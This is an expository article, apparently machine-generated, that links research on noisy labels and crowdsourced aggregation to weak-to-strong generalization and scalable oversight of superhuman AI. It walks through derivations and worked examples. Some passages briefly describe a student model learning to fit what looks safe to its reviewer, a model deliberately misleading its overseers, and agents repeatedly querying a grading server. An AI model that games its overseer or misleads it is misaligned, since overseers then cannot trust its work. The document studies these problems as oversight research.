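# Noisy labels, crowdsourced labels and the supervision of superhuman AI

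## What it means to supervise a model more capable than its overseer

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a model learns a task from examples paired with answers, called labels. In the standard case, as Zhou describes it in *A Brief Introduction to Weakly Supervised Learning*, each label gives the ground truth, meaning the correct answer. Real labels often fall short of that, and since at least the 1970s researchers have studied how to learn from labels that are wrong, cheap or pooled from many people. A newer line of work, mostly motivated by AI safety, addresses the possibility that AI systems will come to do work that no available person can judge well. The two problems overlap because in both a model learns from answers that may be wrong.

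Given inputs x₁ … x_N and labels ỹ₁ … ỹ_N, training adjusts a model f to minimise the average loss, (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), ỹᵢ), where ℓ measures how far the model's output is from the label. The correct answers yᵢ do not appear in this loss. The overseer is the person, group or model whose judgements supply the labels, and the student is the model being trained. The student can learn what the overseer understands about the task only through these labels. Chat assistants are also trained partly in this way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and their preferences are the labels used to train a reward model to predict which response they prefer. Further training then optimises the assistant against the reward model.

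Usually the overseer is better at the task than the model. Someone who labels photographs of dogs and cats makes mistakes but can correct most of them by looking again. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) describes a case where looking again would help little, in which a superhuman assistant writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. The overseer has to judge whether the code does what the user intended and is safe to run, and whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. A reviewer reading 500 lines an hour would need 2,000 hours, about a working year, just to read the code, and could still miss a flaw they lack the expertise to recognize.

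Suppose this reviewer marks code as safe whenever they find nothing wrong with it. They will label code with obvious flaws correctly, but will always mislabel code whose only flaws are beyond their expertise. A student could learn either of two rules from these labels, "the code is safe" or "the code looks safe to this reviewer". The second fits the labels better, so minimising the loss above may lead the student to learn it. Burns and colleagues are still hopeful, because a model that can write complicated code should already represent internally whether the code follows the user's instructions. The labels then only have to bring out an ability the student has, rather than teach it anything new about code.

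### Three literatures on imperfect labels

Research on noisy labels treats a wrong label as the result of a random process acting on a correct one. Song, Kim and colleagues' survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) cites estimates that between 8.0% and 38.5% of the labels in real-world datasets are wrong. The simplest model of the process is a table of probabilities T, where Tᵢⱼ is the chance that an item of true class i receives the label j. If every wrong class is equally likely, the noise is symmetric (or uniform). If annotators mistake dogs for cats more often than for fish, it is asymmetric. In both cases the chance of error depends only on the class. When noise is instance-dependent, the chance of error also depends on the particular input x, so a badly lit photograph may be mislabeled more often than a clear one. Song and colleagues considered this model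 more realistic but noted that it had not yet been studied extensively. The flaws that the code reviewer misses are instance-dependent errors, because whether the label is wrong depends on the code.

Label aggregation tries to infer an item's correct label from several annotators' answers. The simplest method is a majority vote. As Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, the vote implicitly assumes that all annotators are equally reliable and err independently. In the late 1970s Dawid and Skene dropped the first assumption. Their model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, which is a table of error probabilities, and estimates all the matrices from the annotators' answers without ground truth. It keeps a version of the second assumption, that annotators' answers are independent of one another given the true label. Ibrahim and colleagues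 allow an annotator to be a person, a trained model or a fixed rule. Labeling projects can be large; the ImageNet image collection, for example, contains about 14 million annotations from about 25,000 crowd workers.

Weak supervision is the broadest of these fields. Li's *Safe Weakly Supervised Learning* divides it into incomplete supervision (labels for only some of the data), inexact supervision (labels coarser than the task needs) and inaccurate supervision, which includes label noise. A well-known example of weak supervision is Snorkel (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017), a system whose users write small programs called labelling functions instead of labelling by hand. One function might look for the word "causes" between the name of a chemical and the name of a disease. It outputs "true" if the chemical comes first and "false" if the disease does, and abstains if the word is absent.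 Snorkel estimates how accurate each function is from its agreements and disagreements with the others, combines their outputs into probabilistic labels, and trains a separate model on the result. Ratner and colleagues wanted this model to generalize to cases that none of the functions covers. In *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (2022), Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues count crowd workers and previously trained models as labelling functions too. Their definition therefore covers a small model that labels data for a large one.

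### Supervising stronger models

A strong student model is sometimes more accurate than the weak supervisor whose labels trained it. Burns and colleagues called this weak-to-strong generalization. Researchers who study it take the supervisor's labels as given and focus on what the student learns from them.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define scalable oversight as the ability to give models reliable supervision, "in the form of labels, reward signals, or critiques", that stays effective after the models reach broadly human-level performance. An older definition, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces to Amodei and colleagues (2016), is about making good use of a limited amount of human oversight. Researchers also use the term for the methods themselves, and some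 include weak-to-strong generalization. A narrower sense excludes it and covers only methods that improve an overseer's ability to judge work it could not judge unaided. The families of methods that *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) surveys include adversarial protocols, such as debate, and splitting a hard evaluation into parts that people can check. According to *Comprehension Audits*, there is no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using such protocols in production.

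In both lines of work, an experimenter who cannot judge the answers cannot tell whether a method worked. To get around this, Bowman and colleagues used sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed. The experimenter picks a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts grade the result at the end.

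### The weak-to-strong experiment

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published a similar design in December 2023, with a small model in place of the human overseer. It has three steps.

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on ground truth. This is the weak supervisor. Run it on examples it has not seen and keep its predictions as weak labels.
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on the weak labels. This is the student.
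3. Fine-tune the same large model on ground truth instead. Its accuracy is the ceiling, which stands for everything the large model can do on the task when the supervision is good.

The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They covered 22 language-classification datasets, chess puzzles and the preference data used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting, but only slightly on the preference data.

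To compare settings they defined the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student accuracy − weak supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − weak supervisor accuracy)

If a weak supervisor has 60% accuracy, its student has 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student matches its supervisor, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor. With a ceiling of 80%, the same 15-point gain would give a PGR of 0.75, so a PGR means little without the accuracies used to calculate it. When the supervisor's accuracy is close to the ceiling, a change of one or two points can change the PGR substantially.

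In the example, the supervisor gets 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and the student gets 75, so the student must contradict the supervisor on at least 15 of them. A student that reproduced all the supervisor's answers would have a PGR of 0. But training rewards the student for matching the supervisor's labels, which is why Burns and colleagues remark that it is not obvious why students should beat their supervisors at all.

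The design needs ground truth to train the supervisor, train the ceiling model and score all the models. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that nobody will have it for tasks that only superhuman models can solve, but they accept its use for scientific purposes. They also checked results against it many times while developing their methods, although they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks. Two other differences from the real problem could make their results look too good. First, small models may make different errors from people, and a future model trained on human writing may imitate human errors much more easily than today's large models imitate small models' errors. Second, the large model may have seen similar questions with human answers during pretraining, which would make its ability easier to bring out than a skill no person has demonstrated.

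Researchers still use this design. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a model of 0.5 billion parameters supervise one of 4 billion on chat preferences. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents working on the same problem reached 0.97. The agents had no access to the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that had the labels and returned a PGR each time. An overseer of superhuman work would have no such server. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production-scale model, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

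### How close the old and new problems are

Burns and colleagues call their problem a special type of weakly supervised learning and point to the "rich literature" on noisy labels. They caution that their supervisors' errors are instance-dependent and therefore much harder to deal with than uniform noise. They also describe the setting as a hard case of debiasing, which removes a known bias from training data, because here the bias is unknown. Earlier work also trained student models on a teacher model's labels, but most of those students were not much more capable than their teachers.

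"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" predicts that many methods will carry over from semi-supervised learning, in which only part of the data has labels, and from domain adaptation, in which a model must cope with data unlike its training data. One of the paper's more successful techniques, an extra loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, closely resembles a semi-supervised method from 2004. The paper does not specifically predict that noisy-label methods will carry over.

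Later papers have connected the fields more closely. *DC-W2S* (2026), a paper on training models to check biological reasoning, treats Dawid and Skene's model, Snorkel and weak-to-strong generalization as successive approaches to learning from imperfect supervision. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses complementary labels to estimate how well AI systems perform on tasks beyond any single expert. A complementary label is an established kind of weak label that rules out an answer instead of giving the right one.

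### The argument that existing research already covers the problem

If older research on noisy and crowdsourced labels already covers the supervision of superhuman systems, then safety-motivated research on the subject has mostly applied known ideas to a new case. If not, its contribution is to fill the gaps in the older work, and the dispute over whether academia would have done this anyway depends on what those gaps are.

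The argument that the older work covers the whole problem depends on five premises. If one of them fails, the older work may still be useful, but it leaves that part of the problem unsolved.

1. Training on faulty labels can give a model more accurate than the labels. Ratner and colleagues designed Snorkel around this possibility, and weak-to-strong generalization is an instance of it. The premise claims only that it can happen, and gives no assurance that it will on a task nobody can check.

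2. Overseers' errors on tasks beyond them are of a kind that training or aggregation removes. Random slips are of this kind, since they form no pattern for a student to learn and different annotators make different ones. The code reviewer's errors look less promising. They are systematic, meaning that a student can predict them from the input and so learn to reproduce them, and a second reviewer with the same training may well share them.

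3. A good result can be told from a bad one without ground truth. Snorkel does without hand-labelled training data, but Ratner and colleagues still assume a small labelled set for development and another for the final test. For a million lines of superhuman code, someone would have to supply even those few correct labels.

4. The errors do not depend on what the student does. In the usual noisy-label problem the dataset exists before training begins, and nothing the student learns can alter it. In RLHF people judge the student's own outputs, so as the student changes, so does the work they have to judge. Bowman and colleagues also want oversight to hold up when a model is deliberately misleading its overseers.

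5. Supervision consists in supplying labels. On this view the overseer's judgement is a fixed input, and research can only make better use of it. Scalable oversight tries to change the judgement itself, for example by giving the reviewer a critique of the code before they decide.

Therefore, the argument concludes, the existing literatures already address the supervision of superhuman AI.

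## Learning from labels that are sometimes wrong

According to premise 1, a model trained on faulty labels can be more accurate than the labels, and simple experiments support this. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) trained a small neural network on 50,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test collection. With correct labels, the network misread 1.01% of new digits. The researchers then changed each training label to one of the other nine digits with probability 0.5, and the error rose only to 2.29%. When they made 80% of the labels wrong, the error rose to 8.23%, so the network was about 92% accurate after training on labels that were 20% accurate. The PGR in that case would be about 0.91 if measured as in the weak-to-strong experiment, with the network trained on correct labels as the ceiling.

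Guan and colleagues corrupted the labels once, before training, so the network could not average out the errors by seeing the same image with different labels. They concluded that a teacher's accuracy does not limit a network, "provided the teacher's errors are random". Even at 80% noise, the correct digit was the most common label for any kind of image, at 20% against about 9% for each wrong digit. How far the result applies to other overseers depends on which errors count as random.

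### Five models of label noise

Take two classes, +1 and −1, and let ρ be the probability that noise flips a correct label. The noise models below differ in what ρ may depend on, and are ordered roughly from easy to hard.

| Model | Flip probability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | The same ρ < 1/2 for every item | An annotator hits the wrong key on one item in ten, whatever the picture |
| Class-conditional | ρ₊ for class +1 and ρ₋ for class −1, with ρ₊ + ρ₋ < 1 | Annotators miss 30% of tumours but see one in only 5% of healthy scans |
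| Massart | ρ(x) ≤ ρmax < 1/2, varying with the input x | Blurred photographs get more wrong labels than sharp ones, but never more than 40% |
| Tsybakov | P(ρ(x) ≥ 1/2 − t) ≤ A·t^(α/(1−α)) for every t between 0 and 1/2 | A few photographs are so blurred that the label is almost a coin toss |
| General instance-dependent | ρ₊(x) and ρ₋(x), which may be any functions of x | A reviewer passes every program whose flaw is of a kind they do not know |

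The Tsybakov formula limits the fraction of inputs whose flip probability is within t of 1/2. With A = 1 and α = 1/2, at most 1% of inputs may have a flip probability of 0.49 or more. With α = 0.2, the limit rises to 32%, which is why *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* (2020) describes the problem as harder when α is smaller.

Massart and Tsybakov noise are also instance-dependent, but they keep the correct label at least slightly more likely than the wrong one. The general model doesn't require this, but theorists who use it usually assume that ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x) < 1 at every input, so that the label always carries some information about the truth. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) and *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) both make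 this assumption.

### Why symmetric noise leaves the best classifier unchanged

Let η(x) be the probability that an item with features x truly belongs to class +1. The best possible classifier predicts +1 wherever η(x) is above one half. A student trained on noisy labels can only estimate η̃(x), the probability that such an item carries the *label* +1. That happens if the true class is +1 and the noise left the label alone, or if the true class is −1 and the noise flipped it:

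η̃(x) = (1 − ρ₊)η(x) + ρ₋(1 − η(x)) = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)η(x) + ρ₋

If the noise is symmetric, both rates equal ρ. Subtracting one half from each side gives

η̃(x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2ρ)(η(x) − 1/2)

When ρ is below one half, the factor (1 − 2ρ) is positive, so η̃(x) is above one half exactly when η(x) is. With enough data, the model that best fits the noisy labels therefore predicts the same class for each input as the model that best fits the true labels.

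Suppose noise flips 30% of labels at random, so the factor is 0.4. A photograph with a 95% chance of showing a cat then has a 68% chance of being labeled "cat". If every photograph clearly shows either a cat or a dog, a classifier that predicts the more likely label for each one is always right, but it agrees with only 70% of the labels because the other 30% are wrong. A classifier with true accuracy a agrees with a share 0.7a + 0.3(1 − a) = 0.3 + 0.4a of the labels. That share is 66% for a classifier that is 90% accurate and 50% for one that guesses. The noise therefore shrinks the differences in measured accuracy between classifiers but doesn't change their ranking.

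With symmetric noise, a student rewarded for matching its supervisor can become more accurate than the supervisor, because nothing in the input predicts which labels the noise flipped. The student therefore matches the most labels by giving the correct answer every time.

Unequal noise rates shift the decision threshold. If ρ₊ = 0.4 and ρ₋ = 0.1, then η̃(x) reaches one half only where η(x) = 0.8, so a student that ignores the noise will call an item positive only when it is at least 80% likely to be positive. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) showed that moving the threshold on η̃(x) to (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2, here 0.35, restores the best classifier. When every item clearly belongs to one class, the shift doesn't change how items are classified as long as both rates are below one half.

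The derivation applies to each input separately, so the flip probability ρ may also vary with the input x. Menon and colleagues proved that the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the true labels if ρ depends on the input but not on the class, and is below one half everywhere. They also proved that a classifier's excess error, meaning its error above the best achievable, is at most 1/(1 − 2ρmax) times as large on the true labels as on the noisy ones, where ρmax is the highest flip probability for any input. This factor is 2.5 when ρmax is 30% and 50 when it is 49%.

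This protection holds only for a threshold of one half. Menon and colleagues showed that, for any other threshold t, η(x) is above t exactly when η̃(x) is above t + ρ(x)(1 − 2t). A team that will run a program only if it is at least 99% likely to be safe should therefore require a noisy probability of 0.89 where reviewers err 10% of the time, and 0.70 where they err 30% of the time. To apply the rule, the team would have to know the reviewers' error rate on each program.

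With more than two classes, classifiers can tolerate much more random noise. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) showed in *Label Noise* that symmetric noise over K classes leaves the best classifier unchanged until the share of wrong labels reaches (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten digits. Beyond that point, accuracy collapses abruptly. Guan and colleagues saw the same pattern on MNIST, where the network's error rose drastically only once the labels were extremely unreliable.

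### Learning first, memorising later

These results apply to a student with as much data as it needs. A real network has a limited training set and could memorise it, including the wrong labels. Deep networks can even fit pure noise, a finding that *Detecting Learning vs Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) took as its starting point. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit et al., 2017) compared networks trained on real data with networks trained on noise and found that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before memorising.

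Gradients, the signals used to adjust the network's weights during training, help explain why a network learns the right labels before it memorises the wrong ones. Take 100 similar photographs of cats, 70 labelled "cat" and 30 labelled "dog". At the start, every label pushes the shared weights about equally hard, so the 30 wrong labels cancel 30 of the right ones and leave a net push of 40 towards "cat". Once the network predicts "cat" for the whole group, the 70 right labels produce almost no loss and therefore almost no gradient, so most of the gradient comes from the 30 wrong labels. To fit them, the network has to use details peculiar to each photograph, and it begins to memorise. *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data* (2021) describes the same pattern, in which training moves first towards the true optimum and then towards a false one.

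Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested how much label noise can cancel out. They kept the correct labels and added random ones, whereas most earlier experiments had corrupted a share of a fixed dataset, which also reduced the number of correct labels. On MNIST, a network still reached 91% accuracy with 100 random labels added for every correct one, when about 11 labels in 101 were right, compared with 10.1 expected by chance. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, accuracy was over 85% with 10 random labels per correct one.

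To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Rolnick and colleagues also skewed the wrong labels towards particular classes, which did little harm until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the right one. In all these experiments, the chance of error could depend on an image's class but not on the image itself. Measuring accuracy also still required a test set with correct labels.

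### Methods for training on noisy labels

Most methods either change the loss function so that wrong labels affect training less, or use the early phase of training to decide which labels to trust.

**Loss correction.** Natarajan and colleagues looked for a replacement loss ℓ̃ whose average over the noise equals the ordinary loss ℓ on the correct label. For any prediction t, this requires

(1 − ρ₊) ℓ̃(t, +1) + ρ₊ ℓ̃(t, −1) = ℓ(t, +1)

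(1 − ρ₋) ℓ̃(t, −1) + ρ₋ ℓ̃(t, +1) = ℓ(t, −1)

and solving the two equations gives

ℓ̃(t, +1) = [(1 − ρ₋) ℓ(t, +1) − ρ₊ ℓ(t, −1)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

with the mirror image for the label −1. At 30% symmetric noise this is 1.75 times the loss on the given label minus 0.75 times the loss on the other one. Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9. Its ordinary loss, using the negative logarithm, is 0.11 on the correct label and 2.30 on the wrong one. The corrected values are −1.54 and 3.95, and their average, weighted 70 to 30, is 0.11 again, up to rounding. The correction is right on average but swings widely from one label to the next, so it takes more data to settle.

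Even with a corrected loss, label noise can greatly reduce accuracy on small datasets. On a heart-disease dataset of 270 examples, Natarajan and colleagues' corrected loss gave 83% accuracy with 20% of labels flipped and 57% with 40% flipped, hardly better than always predicting the larger class. On a synthetic dataset called "banana", accuracy fell only from 90.8% to 88.5% when 40% of the labels were wrong. But that experiment used their other method, which weights the two classes differently and is equivalent to ordinary training when both classes have the same noise rate. The result is therefore evidence that symmetric noise does little harm, rather than evidence that the correction works.

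**Transition matrices.** Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended the idea to many classes and to deep networks, using the matrix T of label probabilities for each true class. Their "backward" correction multiplies the vector of losses by the inverse of T. The "forward" correction leaves the loss alone and passes the network's predictions through T before comparing them with the label:

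loss for label i = −log Σⱼ Tⱼᵢ p̂(j | x)

If annotators label 30% of dogs as cats, forward correction turns a network's certain prediction of "dog" into a 0.3 probability of the label "cat", so the wrong label adds much less to the loss. Forward correction did better in the paper's experiments.

T is rarely known, so Patrini and colleagues estimated it from the noisy labels. They assumed that each class has at least one "perfect example", an input that certainly belongs to it. A network trained on the noisy labels estimates how often that input would receive each label, which gives one row of T. They found that this estimate was the main limit on the method's performance. Even a correct T may not help a network that can memorise its training set. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018) points out that such a network minimises the corrected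 loss by putting all its confidence in the given label, just as it would without the correction, if each label is more likely to be given to inputs of its own class than to inputs of any other class.

**Robust losses.** For some losses, the values on the two possible labels always add up to a constant C. Under symmetric noise the expected loss is then (1 − ρ)ℓ + ρ(C − ℓ) = (1 − 2ρ)ℓ + ρC, which has the same minimum as ℓ, so nobody needs to know ρ. Mean absolute error has this property, but deep networks learn slowly with it on difficult data. Cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the label, trains well but reacts strongly to labels the model finds implausible. Generalized cross-entropy lies between them:

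L(p) = (1 − p^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1

As q approaches 0, this loss becomes cross-entropy, and at q = 1 it is equivalent to mean absolute error. When the model assigns a label a probability of 0.01, the slope is 100 for cross-entropy, about 4 for q = 0.7 and 1 for q = 1. A low slope protects the model from wrong labels, but it also slows learning from correct labels to which the model assigns a low probability.

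In *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping* (2014), Reed and colleagues introduced a method called bootstrapping, which trains a network on a weighted average of the given label and the network's own current prediction. Suppose a photograph is labelled "dog", but the network gives it a 95% chance of being a cat and a 5% chance of being a dog. With a weight of 0.8 on the label, the training target is 81% dog and 19% cat. The method needs no model of the noise, but it assumes that the predictions are better than the labels where the two disagree. If the network has already learned an error from the labels, bootstrapping reinforces it.

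In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020), Liu and colleagues made more deliberate use of the early phase. They kept a running average of the network's past predictions and penalised the network when its new predictions moved away from that average. When they kept the average but dropped the penalty, the averaged predictions eventually overfitted the wrong labels too.

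**Sample selection.** Because networks fit correct labels first, a label with a high loss early in training is more likely to be wrong. In *Co-teaching* (2018), Han and colleagues trained two networks together. In each batch, each network picks the examples on which its loss is lowest for the other to train on. A single network choosing its own examples would tend to reinforce its mistakes. Using two helps because they start with different weights and make partly different mistakes. The share of examples to discard should match the noise rate, which the experimenter has to know or estimate. Han and colleagues left theoretical guarantees to future work.

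High loss can also mean that an example is hard, and discarding hard examples removes those a model could learn most from. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) found no clear consensus on the best way to find wrong labels. In most of their tests, the best method averaged the model's predictions on its own training examples and compared its score for the given label with its scores for the alternatives. Their benchmark required each method to flag as many labels as the noise rate implies, so it too relied on knowing that rate.

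### What the guarantees assume

Noisy labels alone are not enough to determine the noise rate. If 70% of similar items have the label +1, the items may all be positive with 30% of the labels flipped, or 70% of them may be positive with no errors. Telling these cases apart requires more information. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) says that earlier methods relied on known noise rates, additional assumptions, some clean labels, or several labels for each item. Patrini and colleagues' assumption that perfect examples exist is one such additional assumption. Perfect examples would be misleading for the code reviewer of the previous section, because the programs whose status is certain are mostly those the reviewer finds easy, and the error rate measured on them would be close to zero.

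The amount of data needed grows quickly with the noise. Zhu and colleagues measure the difficulty of an input by its relative signal strength. For two classes this is (η̃(x) − 1/2)/(η(x) − 1/2), or zero if the ratio is negative, so it equals 0.4 everywhere under 30% symmetric noise. They proved that if the signal exceeds κ on all but a fraction ε of inputs, then in the worst case the excess error of any method trained on n noisy labels is at least about

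ε(K − 1)/K + c/(κ√n)

where c is a constant. Keeping the second term fixed takes 1/κ² times as much data, which is about 6 times as much at 30% noise and 100 times at 45%.

Plentiful data does not guarantee that a practical algorithm can find the best classifier. Theorists have studied this problem mostly for halfspaces, which are classifiers with a flat boundary between the classes, under Massart noise, which flips each label with a probability no higher than a ceiling ρmax. Before 2019, nobody knew whether an efficient algorithm could achieve even 49% error when ρmax was 1%, according to *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020). *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) then gave an efficient algorithm with an error only slightly above ρmax. But if ρmax is 30% and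 the noise affects so few inputs that only 1% of labels are wrong, this guarantee still allows an error of about 30%. *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2022) gives evidence that no efficient algorithm can do much better in general. Better guarantees exist when the inputs follow a convenient distribution.

The most important assumption is that the correct label is the most likely one at each input. Zhu and colleagues' bound includes a term, ε(K − 1)/K, for the inputs where the noisy labels favour a wrong class, and this term does not shrink as n grows. If such inputs make up 10% of a two-class task, no method that learns only from the noisy labels can guarantee an excess error below 5%, however many labels it has. Ordinary training that ignores the noise comes within a small factor of this limit, so a more elaborate method can gain little without another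 source of information. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion and uses it to support having human experts clean some of the labels.

The reviewer who passes every program with an unfamiliar flaw breaks this assumption. On such programs ρ₋(x) = 1, because the reviewer always labels an unsafe program as safe. If they would also pass a sound program that looked the same, ρ₊(x) = 0. The two rates then add up to 1, and the label carries no information about whether the program is safe. These theorems don't account for what a pretrained student may have learned about the flaw from other data.

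### Human errors in 2025 and 2026

Human labels for everyday photographs mostly satisfy the majority assumption. CIFAR-10N is a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by crowd workers. Its "worst" label set uses a wrong label for every image that at least one annotator mislabelled, and 40% of its labels are wrong. Zhu and colleagues treated these labels as correct and fitted a linear classifier to the features of DINOv2, a vision model pretrained on images without labels. The classifier was 95.7% accurate, while the best specialised method on the public leaderboard reached 96.3%. The linear classifier did better than the specialised methods on the other CIFAR-10N label sets and on a harder set with 100 classes, where it scored 83% against 74%. A whole network that the researchers trained from scratch overfitted. The wrong labels could not distort DINOv2's features, because the model had learned them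 without labels.

Zhu and colleagues estimated that the noisy labels favoured the wrong class on at most about 4% of images, even though 40% of the labels were wrong. Almost anyone can tell classes such as ships and frogs apart, and most wrong labels were isolated mistakes among correct labels for similar pictures.

Learning from noisy labels is harder with medical images. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) compared ten noisy-label methods and found that all of them lost accuracy as instance-dependent noise increased, meaning noise in which the chance of a wrong label depends on the image. Methods based on transition matrices or on regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, were of limited use. Researchers commonly simulate this noise by projecting an image's features onto random vectors, which has little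 to do with why a doctor might misread the image. The benchmark instead used a model's predictions and uncertainty to place errors on images that were hard to classify. Researchers have not yet settled on a test for this kind of noise, and *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) proposes another.

Researchers can test the majority assumption on photographs because the correct labels exist. Zhu and colleagues got their 4% by training one classifier on the noisy labels and another on the clean ones, then comparing their predictions. That comparison is impossible for work that nobody can judge.

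## Combining the labels of many fallible annotators

When a single reviewer passes a flawed program, a researcher cannot detect the mistake from the labels alone. If several reviewers label the same program, any disagreement shows that at least one is wrong, and the researcher can combine their answers into a label that is often more accurate than any one reviewer's. Premise 2 depends partly on how well this works. If aggregation removes the errors that overseers make on tasks beyond their ability, many weak overseers could replace a single strong one.

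### The jury theorem

The oldest argument for relying on many weak judges is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of annotators choose between two answers, each is right with the same probability p, and they err independently. If p is above one half, the majority becomes more accurate as more annotators join, and its accuracy approaches 100%. Five annotators who are each 70% accurate produce a correct majority whenever three, four or five of them are right, which happens with probability

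10(0.7)³(0.3)² + 5(0.7)⁴(0.3) + (0.7)⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84

With 25 such annotators, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If p is below one half, adding annotators makes the majority less accurate. When five annotators are each 30% accurate, their majority is right only 16% of the time.

The majority's error falls quickly as annotators are added. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) starts from an existing bound, under which the majority of R annotators of equal accuracy p > 1/2 is wrong with probability at most (2√(p(1 − p)))^R. For 100 annotators at 70% accuracy, that is about 1 in 6,000. The paper also gives a condition for the majority to converge on the truth when some annotators are bad. If the competent annotators are 70% accurate and the rest are always wrong, the condition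 requires more than 71% of the crowd to be competent.

Weighting votes by each annotator's accuracy can work much better than taking a simple majority. An annotator who is right 30% of the time on yes-or-no questions is then as useful as one who is right 70% of the time, because the weighting can reverse the less accurate annotator's answers. But this method requires estimating each annotator's accuracy without correct labels to check against.

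### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene published a solution in 1979, and it is still a standard baseline. Their model has three sets of unknowns, written here in the notation that Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian (2018), in *Fast Dawid-Skene*, use, slightly simplified:

- π⁽ᵃ⁾(c, l), the probability that annotator a gives the label l when the correct answer is c. These numbers form the annotator's confusion matrix.
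- p(c), the share of items whose correct answer is c.
- T(q, c), the probability that c is the correct answer to item q.

The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between two calculations. It estimates the confusion matrices from the current probability of each answer, which would be simple counting if the correct answers were known. It then uses Bayes' rule to recompute those probabilities from the matrices. The algorithm can start from the majority vote, setting T(q, c) to 1 for the most common label on each item and to 0 for the others.

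**M-step.** Treat the current T as if it were correct, and count how often each annotator gives each label:

π⁽ᵃ⁾(c, l) = Σ T(q, c) over the items that a labelled l / Σ T(q, c) over all the items that a labelled

p(c) = Σ T(q, c) over all items / number of items

**E-step.** Treat the confusion matrices as if they were correct, and recompute the probability of each answer. If annotator a gave item q the label lₐ, then

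T(q, c) = p(c) Πₐ π⁽ᵃ⁾(c, lₐ) / Σᵣ p(r) Πₐ π⁽ᵃ⁾(r, lₐ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all possible answers r, so the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. Each round makes the observed labels at least as probable under the model as before, but the algorithm can stop at a local optimum, so the result depends on the starting point. Sinha and colleagues' version rounds T to 0 or 1 after every E-step. It converged up to about eight times as fast, with similar accuracy.

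In the following example, five reviewers have labelled a program, and the algorithm has already estimated their confusion matrices.

| Reviewer | Label given | Probability of that label if the program is flawed | Probability of that label if the program is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | flawed | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| B | flawed | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| C | sound | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| D | sound | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| E | sound | 0.35 | 0.70 |
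| Product | | 0.048 | 0.0014 |

Three of the five reviewers call the program sound, but these labels are about 35 times as likely if the program is flawed as if it is sound. The probability that it is flawed is 97% if half of all programs are flawed, and 80% if only one in ten is. A and B outweigh the majority because they rarely call a sound program flawed, whereas C, D and E pass many flawed programs.

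The algorithm can find the reliable annotators because they agree with one another more than the unreliable ones do. In a simplified version with two equally common classes, annotator i has a single accuracy pᵢ. If errors are independent, annotators i and j agree with probability aᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ), which rearranges to

2aᵢⱼ − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1)

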